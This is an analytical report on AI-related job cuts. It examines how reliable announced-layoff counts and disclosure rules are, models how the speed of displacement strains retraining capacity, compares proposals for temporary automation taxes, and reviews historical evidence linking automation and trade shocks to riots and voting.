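| April | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 10,970 | 33% |
| August | 3,462 | 7% |
| September | 3,961 | 9% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

Challenger's monthly count of announced job cuts attributed to AI fell by 97 percent between May and October and then rose almost 17-fold in a month. Agents did not get worse over the summer, so the count can't be tracking what they can do. It depends heavily on when a few large employers make announcements. In November the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and named AI among the reasons. Announced cuts in Ohio, where it has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 in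 November 2025 to 15,790. If about 15,000 of those were Procter & Gamble's and Challenger attributed them to AI, the company's plan accounted for around 70 percent of the national count.

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026) counts 1.6 million layoffs and discharges in October, about 1 percent of all jobs. November's AI cuts equal 1.3 percent of that total, and the monthly average for the year equals 0.8 percent. The total includes people fired for misconduct and some seasonal jobs that ended, so it is not a count of redundancies. Still, all the cuts that Challenger recorded in October, for any reason, came to less than 3 percent of it. The one-fifth share attributed to AI therefore applies only to the layoffs that companies announce, which are a small part of all layoffs.

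Employers have announced AI-related job cuts this year at a rate of about 155,000 a year, or 0.1 percent of US employment. The payroll data suggested that employment of young workers in exposed occupations was falling short by up to 0.25 percent of the workforce a year, nearly all of it because of slower hiring. So layoffs may be the smaller part of AI's effect so far, even if every announcement is accurate.

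### Why the figure can be too high

Employers have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, a practice known as *AI washing*. According to Fortune (2026), the forecasting firm Oxford Economics suspects that some companies "dress up layoffs as a good news story" when the real cause is, for example, hiring too many people earlier. Fortune also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February that some AI washing and some real displacement were happening, and that he did not know the proportions.

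How rarely employers blame tariffs also suggests a bias. *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts* (Human Resources Director) reports that in 2025 they blamed AI for more than 54,000 cuts and tariffs for fewer than 8,000, a gap that economists found hard to believe. By August 2026 they had blamed tariffs for only 331 cuts that year, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026). Employers may prefer to credit AI because it makes them sound modern and, unlike blaming tariffs, doesn't criticise the government.

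Citing AI in layoff announcements often fails to please investors, if that is the aim. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (2026) reports a Financial Times analysis which found that fewer than half of the past year's AI-related announcements were followed by a higher share price the next day. Over the following 30 trading days, the companies did almost 10 percent worse than the Nasdaq index. Many were software firms whose shares had already fallen because investors expected AI to hurt their business. That also fits AI washing, since a company in trouble has reason both to cut staff and to want a better explanation for the cuts.

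Oxford Economics also argued that productivity should be accelerating if firms were automating large numbers of jobs, and it was not. This is a good argument against mass replacement, but it is little help in judging whether the announcements are honest. If agents took over the work of all 142,393 people this year, output per worker would rise by about 0.1 percent, which is too small to detect in national statistics.

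Part of the growth in the series comes from a change of label. Challenger has a separate category, "Technological Update", which covers automation and possibly AI. In the first eight months of 2025, employers attributed 20,219 cuts to that category and only 10,375 to AI, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2025* (2025). In the same months of 2026, the older category had 1,365 cuts and AI had 116,175. Cuts attributed to AI therefore grew 11-fold, but cuts in the two categories combined grew less than fourfold. Some of the earlier cuts may have involved ordinary machinery, so the combined figure doesn't reliably measure growth in AI-related cuts either.

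A second group of cuts is connected to AI, but no agent takes over the work. In March the software company Atlassian announced 1,600 job cuts and said it would put the savings into AI, The Irish Times reports. Autodesk, which makes design software, cut 1,000 jobs, mostly in sales, while moving money towards AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that counts announced job cuts, said of April's cuts across all industries that the money for the roles was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the people in them, according to CME Group. Only replacement shows that agents are taking over a function. To tell whether agents replaced the sales staff Autodesk cut, one would have to know whether the calls they used to make still happen, and who or what makes them.

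In Challenger's August tables, the cuts listed under each reason add up exactly to the month's total, so Challenger counts each cut under only one reason. When a company names AI along with weak demand and a reorganisation, the AI count may include all of its cuts or none of them.

Some cuts also come much later than the announcement. Challenger records the full announced figure even if the plan runs over several years. If Procter & Gamble spread its 15,000 cuts evenly from now to the end of 2030, about 300 jobs would go each month, but the November count includes all 15,000. The count also includes early-retirement offers, and some of the people who accept them would have left soon anyway. Other announced cuts never happen, as when Commonwealth Bank withdrew its 45 voice-bot redundancies.

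Nobody has published a follow-up of the AI announcements to see how many became layoffs, but Econbrowser's *Layoff Announcements* (2026) tested the announcement series as a whole. It used a Granger causality test to check whether past announcements improve a forecast of official layoffs based on past layoffs alone. With the pandemic excluded, they did, and the result was significant at the 1 percent level. On that basis, the post expected layoffs to rise going into 2026. In October 2026, layoffs were 324,000 lower than a year before. Announcements had also fallen over the year, so the relationship may still hold, but January's very high announcement total was a poor guide to the rest of 2026.

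### Why the figure can be too low

Challenger's count of announced layoffs leaves out jobs that employers decide not to fill, such as the hundred or so support jobs that Intercom avoided hiring for. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, sees some evidence that AI is reducing demand for young office workers. That evidence comes mainly from the payroll research that found the 19 percent gap. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, told the Financial Times that AI was enabling much of the decline in hiring, and that she did not find the big layoff announcements credible. If she is right, Challenger's count overstates AI's part in layoffs and misses most of its effect on jobs.

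Contractors can also be left out of the count or appear under another heading. If a call-centre company loses a bank's support work to an AI agent and announces layoffs, it will give the loss of a client as the reason. Challenger's "Contract Loss" category recorded 42,042 cuts in the first eight months of 2026. Most of them probably have nothing to do with AI, since transport companies alone announced more cuts than that, but the table doesn't identify the ones that do. A count of Klarna's own layoffs would also have missed its outsourced support staff.

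Some companies avoid naming AI because customers may dislike the idea, remaining staff may fear they are next, and unions may contest the claim. They can call the same cuts restructuring, the reason employers gave for 73,649 cuts through August. Some of the 20,219 cuts listed under "Technological Update" in 2025 may also be due to AI, because employers that wanted credit for using AI had little reason to choose a vaguer term.

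### What employers have to tell governments

Legal notices of layoffs should be more reliable than press releases because employers file them with the state, but federal law does not require employers to explain why they are cutting jobs. Under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, companies with at least 100 employees generally have to give 60 days' notice of a large layoff or closure. *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that the number of workers in these notices rises before state unemployment claims do, and that the notices improve forecasts of the unemployment rate.

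Since March 2025, the form employers file under New York's version of the federal layoff-notice law has included a box to tick if technological innovation or automation contributed to the layoffs. Employers who tick it have to name the technology, such as AI or robots. By early 2026, about 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had filed notices and none had ticked the box, according to press reports.

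This result is hard to reconcile with the announcements. If AI had been a cause at 3 percent of those companies and all of them had answered truthfully, the chance that none of them ticked the box would be below 1 percent. AI may really have been that rare as a cause in 2025, when it accounted for less than 5 percent of the cuts Challenger counted, and most of the cuts attributed to AI were at a small number of companies. But an employer gains nothing from ticking the box, and a signed statement to a state agency could come up later in a lawsuit or a dispute with a union. The same company can tell investors that AI makes it more efficient and tell the state that its layoffs have other causes, and both statements might be defensible if there were several reasons for the cuts.

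The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a US Senate bill, would require much more disclosure. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it in November 2025. Every quarter, large companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off, hired and retrained, and how many positions they had decided not to fill, because of AI. The Department would publish the results. If Congress passed it, the law would produce the first official count of positions left unfilled because of AI. It would still rely on employers to judge whether AI was a substantial cause, a judgment that New York's employers have avoided, and it would group the results by industry, not by business function.

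Europe's rules are older and broader. European Union law requires employers planning collective redundancies to tell public authorities their reasons and the number of workers affected. The British form has long listed the introduction of new technology as a possible reason. Neither the EU law nor the British form was designed to distinguish AI agents from other new technology, such as packing machines. The Census Bureau's proposed questions on AI and new employees would cover far more US firms than any layoff notice, but businesses would not have to answer them.

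### Whether an announcement can show that a function is closing

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' published tables sort job cuts by industry, state and reason, but not by whether the people who left worked in support, accounting or software development. The *Challenger Report* (2025) uses the category "Closing" for the closure of a "store, unit, or department". This category is separate from AI, so a company that closes its accounts department and gives the work to agents would appear under only one of the two. Most of the 91,373 cuts listed under "Closing" through August also came from events such as shops shutting.

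Individual announcements are more useful than the totals. Procter & Gamble plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent in about four years, or 5 to 7.5 percentage points a year, although AI is only one of the reasons and the company could still change its plans. Salesforce gave the size of its support staff before and after. Few other public sources give this much detail about one function. Challenger already reads every announcement, so it could add a column for the function affected. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2006 trial, most employers had little trouble naming the functions that their layoffs affected.

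WARN notices are the best public evidence of an actual closure. The federal rules treat the shutdown of an "operating unit" as a closure, and an operating unit can be a distinct workforce function at a single site. A company that closes a support desk of 50 or more people in one building therefore has to give notice even if everyone else there keeps working. The full notice to the state normally lists the job titles and the number of people in each, so a researcher can recognise a support desk or a payroll office. Many states' public lists show only the employer, place, date and total, so researchers have to request the full notices one by one.

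Slow closures don't appear even in this source. Suppose a support desk has 200 people, 30 percent leave each year, and the company gives their cases to an AI agent instead of replacing them. After four years, 48 people remain. The company can then close the desk without a federal notice, because fewer than 50 people lose their jobs, and it may never have announced a layoff. A remote team spread over several states can fall below the threshold from the start.

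A closure also doesn't show who does the work afterwards. If a notice lists 80 customer service representatives, the company may have given their calls to an AI agent, a contractor in another country or a larger office two states away. Job postings can partly answer this, because a company that moved the work to another office will usually advertise the same jobs there. But contractors' postings rarely name the client, so a researcher who finds no new postings from the company still can't be sure that AI agents took over.

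## Why the speed of displacement matters when the end point is the same

Nobody knows how many jobs agents will eventually take over. Whatever the total, speed matters because people who lose their jobs need training and vacancies, and an economy can provide only a limited amount of each in a year. Levy Yeyati isolates the effect of speed by fixing the total amount of automation and changing only its timing.

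### How many people lose their jobs each year

In the model, AI eventually automates 35 percent of the work that people do. A tenth of that has already happened at the start, so the remaining automation displaces 31.5 percent of the workforce whether adoption is slow or fast. The *displacement flow* is the share of the workforce that loses its jobs each year:

displacement flow = s × k × a × (1 − a)

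Here s is the total share automated, k is the growth rate of the logistic curve and a is adoption so far. Adoption grows fastest at the halfway point, at a rate of k/4 a year, so

peak flow = s × k / 4

On the slow path, adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent. Here k is 0.3, so displacement peaks at 0.35 × 0.3 / 4, or 2.625 percent of the workforce a year, which matches the figure in the paper. On the fast path, which takes 4.4 years, k is 1 and the same formula gives 8.75 percent. The peak comes after 7.3 years on the slow path and 2.2 years on the fast path.

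For comparison, US employers laid off or discharged about 1 percent of their workers in October 2026, or roughly 12 percent a year at that rate. The slow path would add about a fifth to that annual rate at its peak, and the fast path would add almost three quarters. The additional people laid off would also have more trouble finding new jobs, since many of their occupations would be shrinking everywhere.

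A low rate of displacement today is weak evidence about the size of the peak. The payroll data suggested a shortfall of at most 0.25 percent, while even the slow path displaces 0.95 percent of the workforce a year at 10 percent adoption. That could mean that k is only 0.08 and the passage will take 55 years. But 0.25 percent also fits the fast path if adoption is still at 0.7 percent, and in that case the peak of 8.75 percent is about five years away.

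### The queue for new work

Displaced workers in the model have to retrain and find a job in another part of the economy. Without crowding, this takes about nine and a half months on average. But the number of people who can finish in a year has a ceiling, Z, which is the economy's adjustment capacity:

workers finishing per year = Z × (1 − e^(−1.26 × U/Z))

U is the number of people in the queue, and 1.26 is the yearly rate at which they finish when there is no crowding. In the main scenario, Z equals the peak flow of the slow path, 2.625 percent of the workforce a year. The formula then gives:

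| People in the queue (share of workforce) | Finishing per year (share of workforce) | Average time to finish at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.0 years |
| 5% | 2.4% | 2.1 years |
| 10% | 2.6% | 3.8 years |

Workers in the queue can also leave the labour force, for example through early retirement or a disability pension. Each worker gets a chance to leave every few years, on average, and takes it if leaving is worth more than staying. A long queue makes staying less attractive because the new job is further off, and wages in that job may be lower because many retrained workers arrive at about the same time.

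Levy Yeyati set this decision so that 8.0 percent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good on the slow path, based on a January 2024 US survey of 1,425 displaced workers. In the model's results, the share rises to 26.0 percent on the fast path. The extra 18 points equal 5.7 percent of the workforce, or about 9 million of 160 million workers. With half the capacity, the share rises from 24.4 to 45.3 percent.

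The 8 percent is a rough measure because the survey covered each person only once and could not identify who would later return to work. The figure was about 4 percent among people aged 20 to 34 and 18 percent among those aged 55 to 67. The model uses the same exit decision for everyone, so it can't show how much of the extra harm would fall on older workers.

### How large the gains have to be

Faster adoption also brings the productivity gains forward. Levy Yeyati calculates that AI must raise output per worker by 12.0 percent between the start and full adoption for the fast path to be worth its extra costs, if only market output counts. The required gain falls to 7.2 percent if time outside work also has value, which Levy Yeyati puts at 58 percent of the lost earnings. Published estimates of the gain range from 1.4 to 9.4 percent. Only the highest exceeds 7.2 percent, and none reaches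 12.0 percent.

Those estimates come from different studies than the 35 percent figure, so they may be too low for automation on that scale. As a rough check, we can calculate how much cheaper agents would have to be than people. If wages are 60 percent of output, the remaining 31.5 percent of work costs 18.9 percent of output. To reach the fast path's break-even point of 7.2 percent, agents would have to do that work for 38 percent less than people, including the costs of installing and checking them. To reach 12.0 percent, they would have to do it for 63 percent less. A saving of 38 percent seems plausible for routine support queries, but it may not be for work that people have to check closely.

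The required gain is 3.4 percent with double the retraining capacity and 9.0 percent with half. With a sixth of the capacity it falls to 7.6 percent, because so many people leave the labour force even on the slow path that speeding up adds less harm. A low required gain can therefore mean either that a country copes well with displacement or that it copes badly at any speed.

### What one more displaced worker costs the others

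When the queue is long, newcomers mostly take places that other people would have had. If 5 percent of the workforce is in the queue and 100 more people join, about 48 of the newcomers would finish each year, but the total number finishing would rise by only about 11. The others in the queue would lose more than 35 places a year.

At the peak of the slow path, one more displaced worker causes a loss worth 2.51 years of average earnings. The worker's own transition accounts for 1.22 years, and the delay to other people accounts for 1.29. Doubling capacity reduces the loss to other people to 0.31 years.

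An employer has no reason to consider others' losses. If the same worker loses the job five years later, the total loss is 1.22 years of earnings instead of 2.51, and discounting explains less than half of the difference. A firm that bears none of these losses will automate a support job now if it gains the equivalent of half a year's earnings by not waiting five years, even though waiting would have spared workers 1.29 years of earnings. The exact amounts are uncertain because the calculation holds wages after retraining constant and the model's capacity is assumed rather than measured.

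### Taxes that slow automation for a while

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) gives a different reason to slow automation temporarily, which is that displaced workers can't borrow. Their income drops at first and partly recovers later, so money is worth most to them in the early years. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate. In a model fitted to US routine jobs since 1980, the best policy slows automation so that it reaches its halfway point in 22 years instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent.

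The government could compensate displaced workers directly, but Beraja and Zorzi estimate that matching the benefit of slower automation would cost about $19,000 per worker, or $1.1 trillion in total. The total is about 40 times the value of the existing US aid programme for workers hurt by trade, if its 2022 budget continued indefinitely.

In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) consider workers who chose a routine occupation long ago and can no longer change. Young people can still choose other skills, so the case for a robot tax disappears when the older workers retire. Their VoxEU summary adds that earlier structural changes were often slow enough for older people to keep their jobs while their children adapted.

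Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, also recommend a temporary tax, to spread the losses of disrupted workers more fairly. But they find no benefit from slower technological progress. A small tax mainly stops barely profitable projects and raises revenue for the government, while slower progress makes every project more expensive and raises no revenue.

| Study | Reason to intervene | Tax on automation |
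|---|---|---|
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers can't borrow | About 5%, rising to 6.5–7% after a decade, then falling to zero by about year 25 |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Older workers can't change occupation | 7%, 3% and 1% in successive decades, then zero |
| Lehr and Restrepo | Some workers bear heavy losses during the transition | 7.5–10% for a decade, then phased out |

All three describe technologies that spread over decades. On Levy Yeyati's fast path, the peak comes after about two years, so a tax phased in over a decade would reach its highest rate too late.

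Estimates of how quickly people move also differ. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7 percent of workers in routine jobs leave for undisrupted work each year, while workers in Levy Yeyati's study need less than a year to move when there is no crowding. The first figure covers everyone in a declining occupation, including people who still have jobs. The second is optimistic for displaced workers as a whole because it comes from people who completed a training course and were working some months later.

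*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives a further reason for a tax. When a firm automates, the workers it displaces spend less, which reduces demand for every firm's products. In a market of ten equal firms, each bears only a tenth of the loss it causes, so the paper proposes a tax equal to the other nine tenths. To apply the tax, the government would have to observe how much each firm automates, and the sources reviewed so far rarely show that.

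### What delay would cost

Slower adoption also delays the benefits. If full adoption raises output per worker by 9.4 percent, the fast path delivers about 94 percent of that gain by year five and the slow path about 26 percent. Output per worker in year five would therefore be lower on the slow path by about 6.4 percent of its starting level, which would affect everyone, including people who were never at risk of losing their jobs.

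Cheaper products can also increase demand enough to keep people in work. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulates a small labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people at 70 percent of the human wage. The result depends on demand elasticity, the percentage by which a firm's sales rise when it cuts its price by 1 percent:

| Demand elasticity | Rise in unemployment, percentage points |
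|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 0.3 |

AI ends up with about a third of the jobs in every case. Where demand responds strongly, firms create enough new positions for people to keep their jobs. When AI costs as much as a person, unemployment rises by 9.2 percentage points, because firms expand less and AI still fills many of the openings.

The simulation has 300 job seekers and fixed wages, so its numbers are not forecasts. An elasticity of 4 or 8 is more realistic for one firm that takes customers from its rivals than for a whole industry. Demand for customer support probably rises little when its cost falls, since few people ask more billing questions just because the company can answer them for less.

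*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a forecast for the United States by the consultancy McKinsey, concludes that the economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. It still projects that 6 to 16 million workers will need a new occupation, depending on the pace of automation and its effect on labour demand. Only about one in seven could move with little or no retraining. If 16 million people had to move over ten years, retraining the rest would require places for less than 0.9 percent of the workforce each year, a third of the capacity in Levy Yeyati's main scenario. If they had to move within three years, it would require places for 2.9 percent each year, which is more than that capacity. New jobs therefore reduce the eventual harm, but displacement could still happen faster than workers can be retrained.

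### Whether retraining is really the bottleneck

The evidence on retraining is mixed, but *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) supports the idea that training places are valuable. It found that training raised the earnings of workers from highly exposed occupations by about $900 a quarter before 2020 and $2,900 by 2022–2024, mostly because they moved into less exposed occupations.

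*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) is less encouraging. It analyses more than 23 million records of participants in the main federal workforce programme from 2017 to 2023, and finds that the programme rarely moved them into work less exposed to automation. Many returned to their old field. The two studies measure exposure differently, and this one uses how routine a job is, which may miss the kinds of office work that agents affect. But if people mostly return to their old field, training places matter less than vacancies in that field, which agents may have filled.

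Formal training also covers only a tiny share of the people the model assumes can move into new work. That number is about 4.2 million a year in the main scenario, while the federal programme trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year. Nearly all of the 4.2 million would have to move through employers, colleges or their own job search.

Some displaced workers can change jobs more easily than others. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, found that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million US workers in the most exposed occupations have better than average means to change jobs. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative work, are highly exposed and poorly placed to move. Even if an economy can absorb displaced workers overall, many former clerks could still be waiting for new jobs.

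In Levy Yeyati's test, capacity growth of 5 percent a year during the transition lowers the gain that the fast path needs only from 7.2 to 6.5 percent, partly because capacity has grown by just 12 percent when the fast path peaks. Doubling capacity before displacement begins lowers the required gain to 3.4 percent, so preparing early helps much more.

If agents took over the same 35 percent of work in two equal waves five years apart, each on the fast path, the peak would be about half as high. But the model assumes that retrained workers stay in their new jobs, and a second wave could send some of them back to the queue. The required gain rises with the total amount of work automated, reaching 9.9 percent if agents take over 45 percent of work instead of 35.

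The model also omits new kinds of work. Gupta and Kumar list 17 emerging roles, such as reviewing agents' output, and assume that new roles replace 50 to 80 percent of displaced positions. But as with the telephone operators, new kinds of work may help people who enter the workforce later more than those who lost their jobs.

A more basic objection is that firms can shrink by hiring fewer people, which was also the first adjustment in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*. That creates no queue of laid-off workers, but it works only while voluntary departures keep up with displacement. On a logistic curve with growth rate k, the number of people still doing the work falls by a fraction k × a each year, where a is adoption. If 30 percent leave voluntarily each year, the slow path never requires layoffs, because k × a stays below 30 percent. On the fast path, layoffs begin once adoption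 reaches 30 percent, after about 16 months. If only 15 percent leave each year, layoffs begin at 50 percent adoption on the slow path and at 15 percent on the fast one.

This calculation treats each function as one large team, but a firm that switches its whole support desk to agents in a month will lay people off on either path.

### Forecasts that assume the adoption curve

Levy Yeyati compares two speeds without predicting which will happen. Gupta and Kumar use an assumed logistic adoption curve to estimate when the change will happen in five US regions. They score each occupation by how well agents can do its tasks and whether agents can do them without handing work back to a person. They then multiply the score by the curve's value for the region and year, and count an occupation as at moderate risk when the result reaches 0.35.

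The curve is the same for every occupation in a region, so it determines the timing. Under the main assumption for the San Francisco Bay Area, a k of 0.85, 70.8 percent of the 236 occupations reach moderate risk by 2027. The share is only 2.5 percent with a k of 0.40 and 87.3 percent with a k of 1.20. It varies this much because the occupations' scores are close together. Lowering k from 0.85 to 0.40 reduces every 2027 score by about 18 percent, which puts most occupations just below the moderate-risk threshold.

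When Gupta and Kumar fitted a curve to the share of job advertisements related to AI, they got a k of about 0.13. With that value and their other settings unchanged, even the top-scoring occupation, credit analysts, would reach only about 0.28 in 2027, and none would be at moderate risk. The right speed may not be 0.13, because advertisements for AI specialists don't measure how much work agents do. Depending on the speed chosen, the 2027 forecast ranges from no occupations at moderate risk to nearly all of them.

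Gupta and Kumar's scores did not predict employment growth between 2023 and 2024. Across 296 pairs of occupation and region, the rank correlation between the two was −0.04, where −1 would mean that a higher score always went with lower growth. This is a weak test because few agents were in use then. They committed to publishing the following year's result whatever it was.

Measuring the speed of displacement would be better than assuming it. The Census Bureau's figures on firms using AI gave a speed, k, of about 0.5, which in Levy Yeyati's formula means a peak flow of 4.4 percent of the workforce a year. But those figures count firms, and the share of work that agents do could be growing much faster or more slowly.

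## How fast job loss affects politics

Elections come at fixed intervals, so faster displacement means more job loss between one vote and the next. On Levy Yeyati's fast path, agents would displace about 27 percent of the workforce within a four-year term, compared with 6 percent on the slow path. Voters on the slow path could replace a government that handled the change badly while most of the displacement was still ahead, but on the fast path most of it would have happened before they could vote.

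Political instability can take several forms. Voters may move to radical or anti-establishment parties, workers may strike or march, and protests may turn into arson, riots or attacks on officials. Governments may also lose the ability to collect taxes, pay benefits and carry out their decisions. Most of the evidence concerns votes, which are the easiest of these to measure because every district reports them in the same way. Changes in voting are also the mildest sign of instability, since elections are meant to let voters replace governments.

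### What a test of speed would need

To isolate the political effect of speed, a study has to compare places that lost the same share of jobs over different lengths of time. Suppose two towns of equal size each lose 1,000 jobs, one in a year and the other over ten years. If only voters in the first town turn to a radical party, speed is a plausible reason.

Most researchers measure job loss in every place over the same period. If that period is eight years, a town that lost twice as many jobs as its neighbour also lost them twice as fast on average. No statistical method can then separate the political effect of how many jobs were lost from the effect of how fast they were lost.

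### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

The best-documented case of machines leading to violence is the Captain Swing riots, which began in Kent in August 1830. There were more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, including arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on the authorities. The army eventually put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

The rioters were farm workers and village craftsmen, and one of their main targets was the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine raised output per worker about fivefold.

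In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) compared 9,674 parishes and found that riots broke out in 26.1 percent of those with a recorded threshing machine and 13.6 percent of the others. They located the machines using agricultural surveys from the period and newspaper advertisements from 1800 to 1830, such as those offering a farm with a threshing machine for sale.

Farmers may have avoided buying threshing machines where labourers were already angry, which would hide part of the machines' effect on rioting. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil type, which were unrelated to local anger. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830, although they had been no calmer than other parishes before. By this method, each additional recorded machine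 led to about 6.4 more riots, compared with about 0.4 in a simple comparison of parishes.

The higher estimate of 6.4 riots per machine can't be quite right. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, so machines would have caused 0.40 riots per parish, but only 0.31 took place. The margin of error runs from about 3 to 9.5, and a value near the bottom would mean that machines caused about two thirds of the riots. The lower estimate of 0.4 would mean they caused only 8 percent, which is probably too little because the records miss most machines. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 had a published advertisement mentioning one.

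Caprettini and Voth describe the change as large and rapid. However, their data show how many threshing machines each parish had, but not how quickly they arrived. Andrew Meikle invented the machine in 1786, and farmers bought more of them after 1810, so some labourers had lived with it for twenty years before they rioted. Bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium helped set off the 1830 unrest. A long loss of income followed by a bad year fits the evidence as well as a sudden shock does.

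### Chinese imports and American elections

Imports from China are the usual modern example of a fast shock. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 percent in 2000 to 15.1 percent in 2010, and parts of the United States that made competing goods lost jobs and stayed poorer for years.

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, measured how much each local labour market was exposed. They took the growth of Chinese imports in every industry and weighted it by the industry's share of local jobs. To leave out changes in American demand, they used only the part of the growth that came from China's increasing ability to export. They then compared places more exposed than three quarters of the country with places less exposed than three quarters of it:

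| Outcome | Period | Difference in the more exposed places |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout in elections to Congress | 2002–2010 | +2.6 points |
| Chance of electing a Republican to the House | 2002–2010 | +11.8 points |
| Chance of electing a conservative Republican | 2002–2016 | +13.2 points |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | 2000–2008 | +0.9 points |
| Donations from the most left-wing third of donors | 2002–2010 | +35% |
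| Donations from the most right-wing third of donors | 2002–2010 | +23% |

Many of these estimates are only borderline significant. The Republican Party won more seats in Congress even though its overall share of the vote did not rise, probably because it gained votes in close districts and lost some in safe ones. A modest shift in votes in close districts can therefore change who governs.

The same shock also helped conservative Republicans in counties with a white majority and liberal Democrats in the others. Moderate Democrats lost the most in both groups of counties.

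The political effect of competition from Chinese imports came late but lasted. China's export boom was almost complete by 2008, yet the exposed districts were no more likely to elect a Republican in 2004, 2006 or 2008. They became more likely to do so in 2010, when the conservative Tea Party movement brought many new Republicans into Congress, and they still were in 2016. Viewing habits changed sooner, as Fox News, a right-leaning channel, gained market share in the exposed areas, and about four fifths of that gain had happened by 2008. Voters' anger may not have changed election results until candidates spoke to it.

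The study can't separate the effect of a shock's speed from the effect of its size. It measures the total growth of imports between 2002 and 2010, so the places with the largest shocks also had the fastest ones.

The China shock is also an imperfect guide to the politics of AI because it differed from most automation in more than speed. Autor and colleagues point out that import competition hit particular factory towns and workers, especially men without much education, while new technology has affected rich cities too. Voters could also blame a foreign rival for the China shock. And imports shrank local firms, whereas firms that adopt robots tend to be successful. Italo Colantone, quoted by Bocconi University, finds this somewhat reassuring because successful firms produce money that governments can redistribute.

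Slow national job loss can affect a town as much as fast loss if it is concentrated in a few places. Levy Yeyati's slow path displaces 2.6 percent of the workforce a year at its peak. If all of those losses fell on a third of the country's districts, those districts would lose 7.9 percent a year, close to the fast path's national peak of 8.75 percent. The result might resemble the China shock even at a slow national pace if AI agents mostly closed large support centres in a few towns, but it might not even at a faster pace if they removed one or two jobs from every office.

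### Industrial robots and the radical right

Robots are a closer comparison to agents, because in both cases an employer chooses a machine over a person. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig studied 83 national elections in 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016 in *We Were the Robots* (2019). They estimated how many robots each region had probably acquired, based on the industries it specialised in before robots arrived. To separate the effect of robots from the effect of local booms, they predicted each country's robot purchases from those of other countries.

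Regions one standard deviation more exposed to automation gave radical-right parties 1.8 percentage points more of the vote, almost a third of those parties' average share of 5.7 percent. Left-wing parties gained nothing, and mainstream left parties may have lost votes, although workers at risk of automation tend to want more redistribution.

The researchers also analysed nearly 100,000 people in a European survey. They estimated each person's exposure from age, sex, education and the jobs that similar people used to hold in the same region. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised the chance of a radical-right vote by 1.3 to 2.8 points, depending on how the researchers rated occupations. The 2021 published version reports a 3.5-point gap in that chance between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure, according to Bocconi University, where all three researchers work.

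The regional measure counts only the robots that arrived in the two years before each election, which makes it closer to a speed than the other studies' measures. But a region full of car factories probably bought many robots in every two-year period, so it would have both many recent robots and a large total. The researchers could separate the two by putting recent additions and the robots already installed into the same equation. If recent additions still affected votes, that would be evidence that the speed of adoption matters.

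Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, found that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher in US local labour markets with greater exposure to robots. They estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if exposure had not increased in the years just before the election, which would have given her the presidency.

Autor and colleagues did a similar calculation for trade and found that the same three states would have flipped if Chinese imports had grown half as much. Both results can be true, because Trump won each state by less than one percentage point. In an election that close, almost any influence on voters could have been decisive, so neither result shows that the influence was large.

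| Study | Exposure measured | Political outcome | Can it isolate speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caprettini and Voth | Machines recorded from 1800 to 1830 | Riots, 1830–1832 | No, it counts machines |
| Autor and colleagues | Growth of imports over a fixed period | Votes, seats and donations, to 2016 | No, larger shocks were also faster |
| Anelli and colleagues | Robots added in the two years before an election | Radical-right vote, 1993–2016 | Partly, but it does not control for earlier robots |
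| Frey and colleagues | Exposure to robots, including the recent increase | Vote for Trump, 2016 | Partly, since one scenario removes the recent increase |

### Why speed could still matter

Nobody has isolated the effect of speed, but there are good reasons to expect it to matter. The most direct is that a fast shock uses up the other jobs nearby. Caprettini and Voth divided their parishes by distance from 15 manufacturing centres, and the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the nearer half as in the farther half. Labourers who could leave for a factory town had less reason to riot. A long queue for new work, like the one in Levy Yeyati's model, would remove that option for many people at once.

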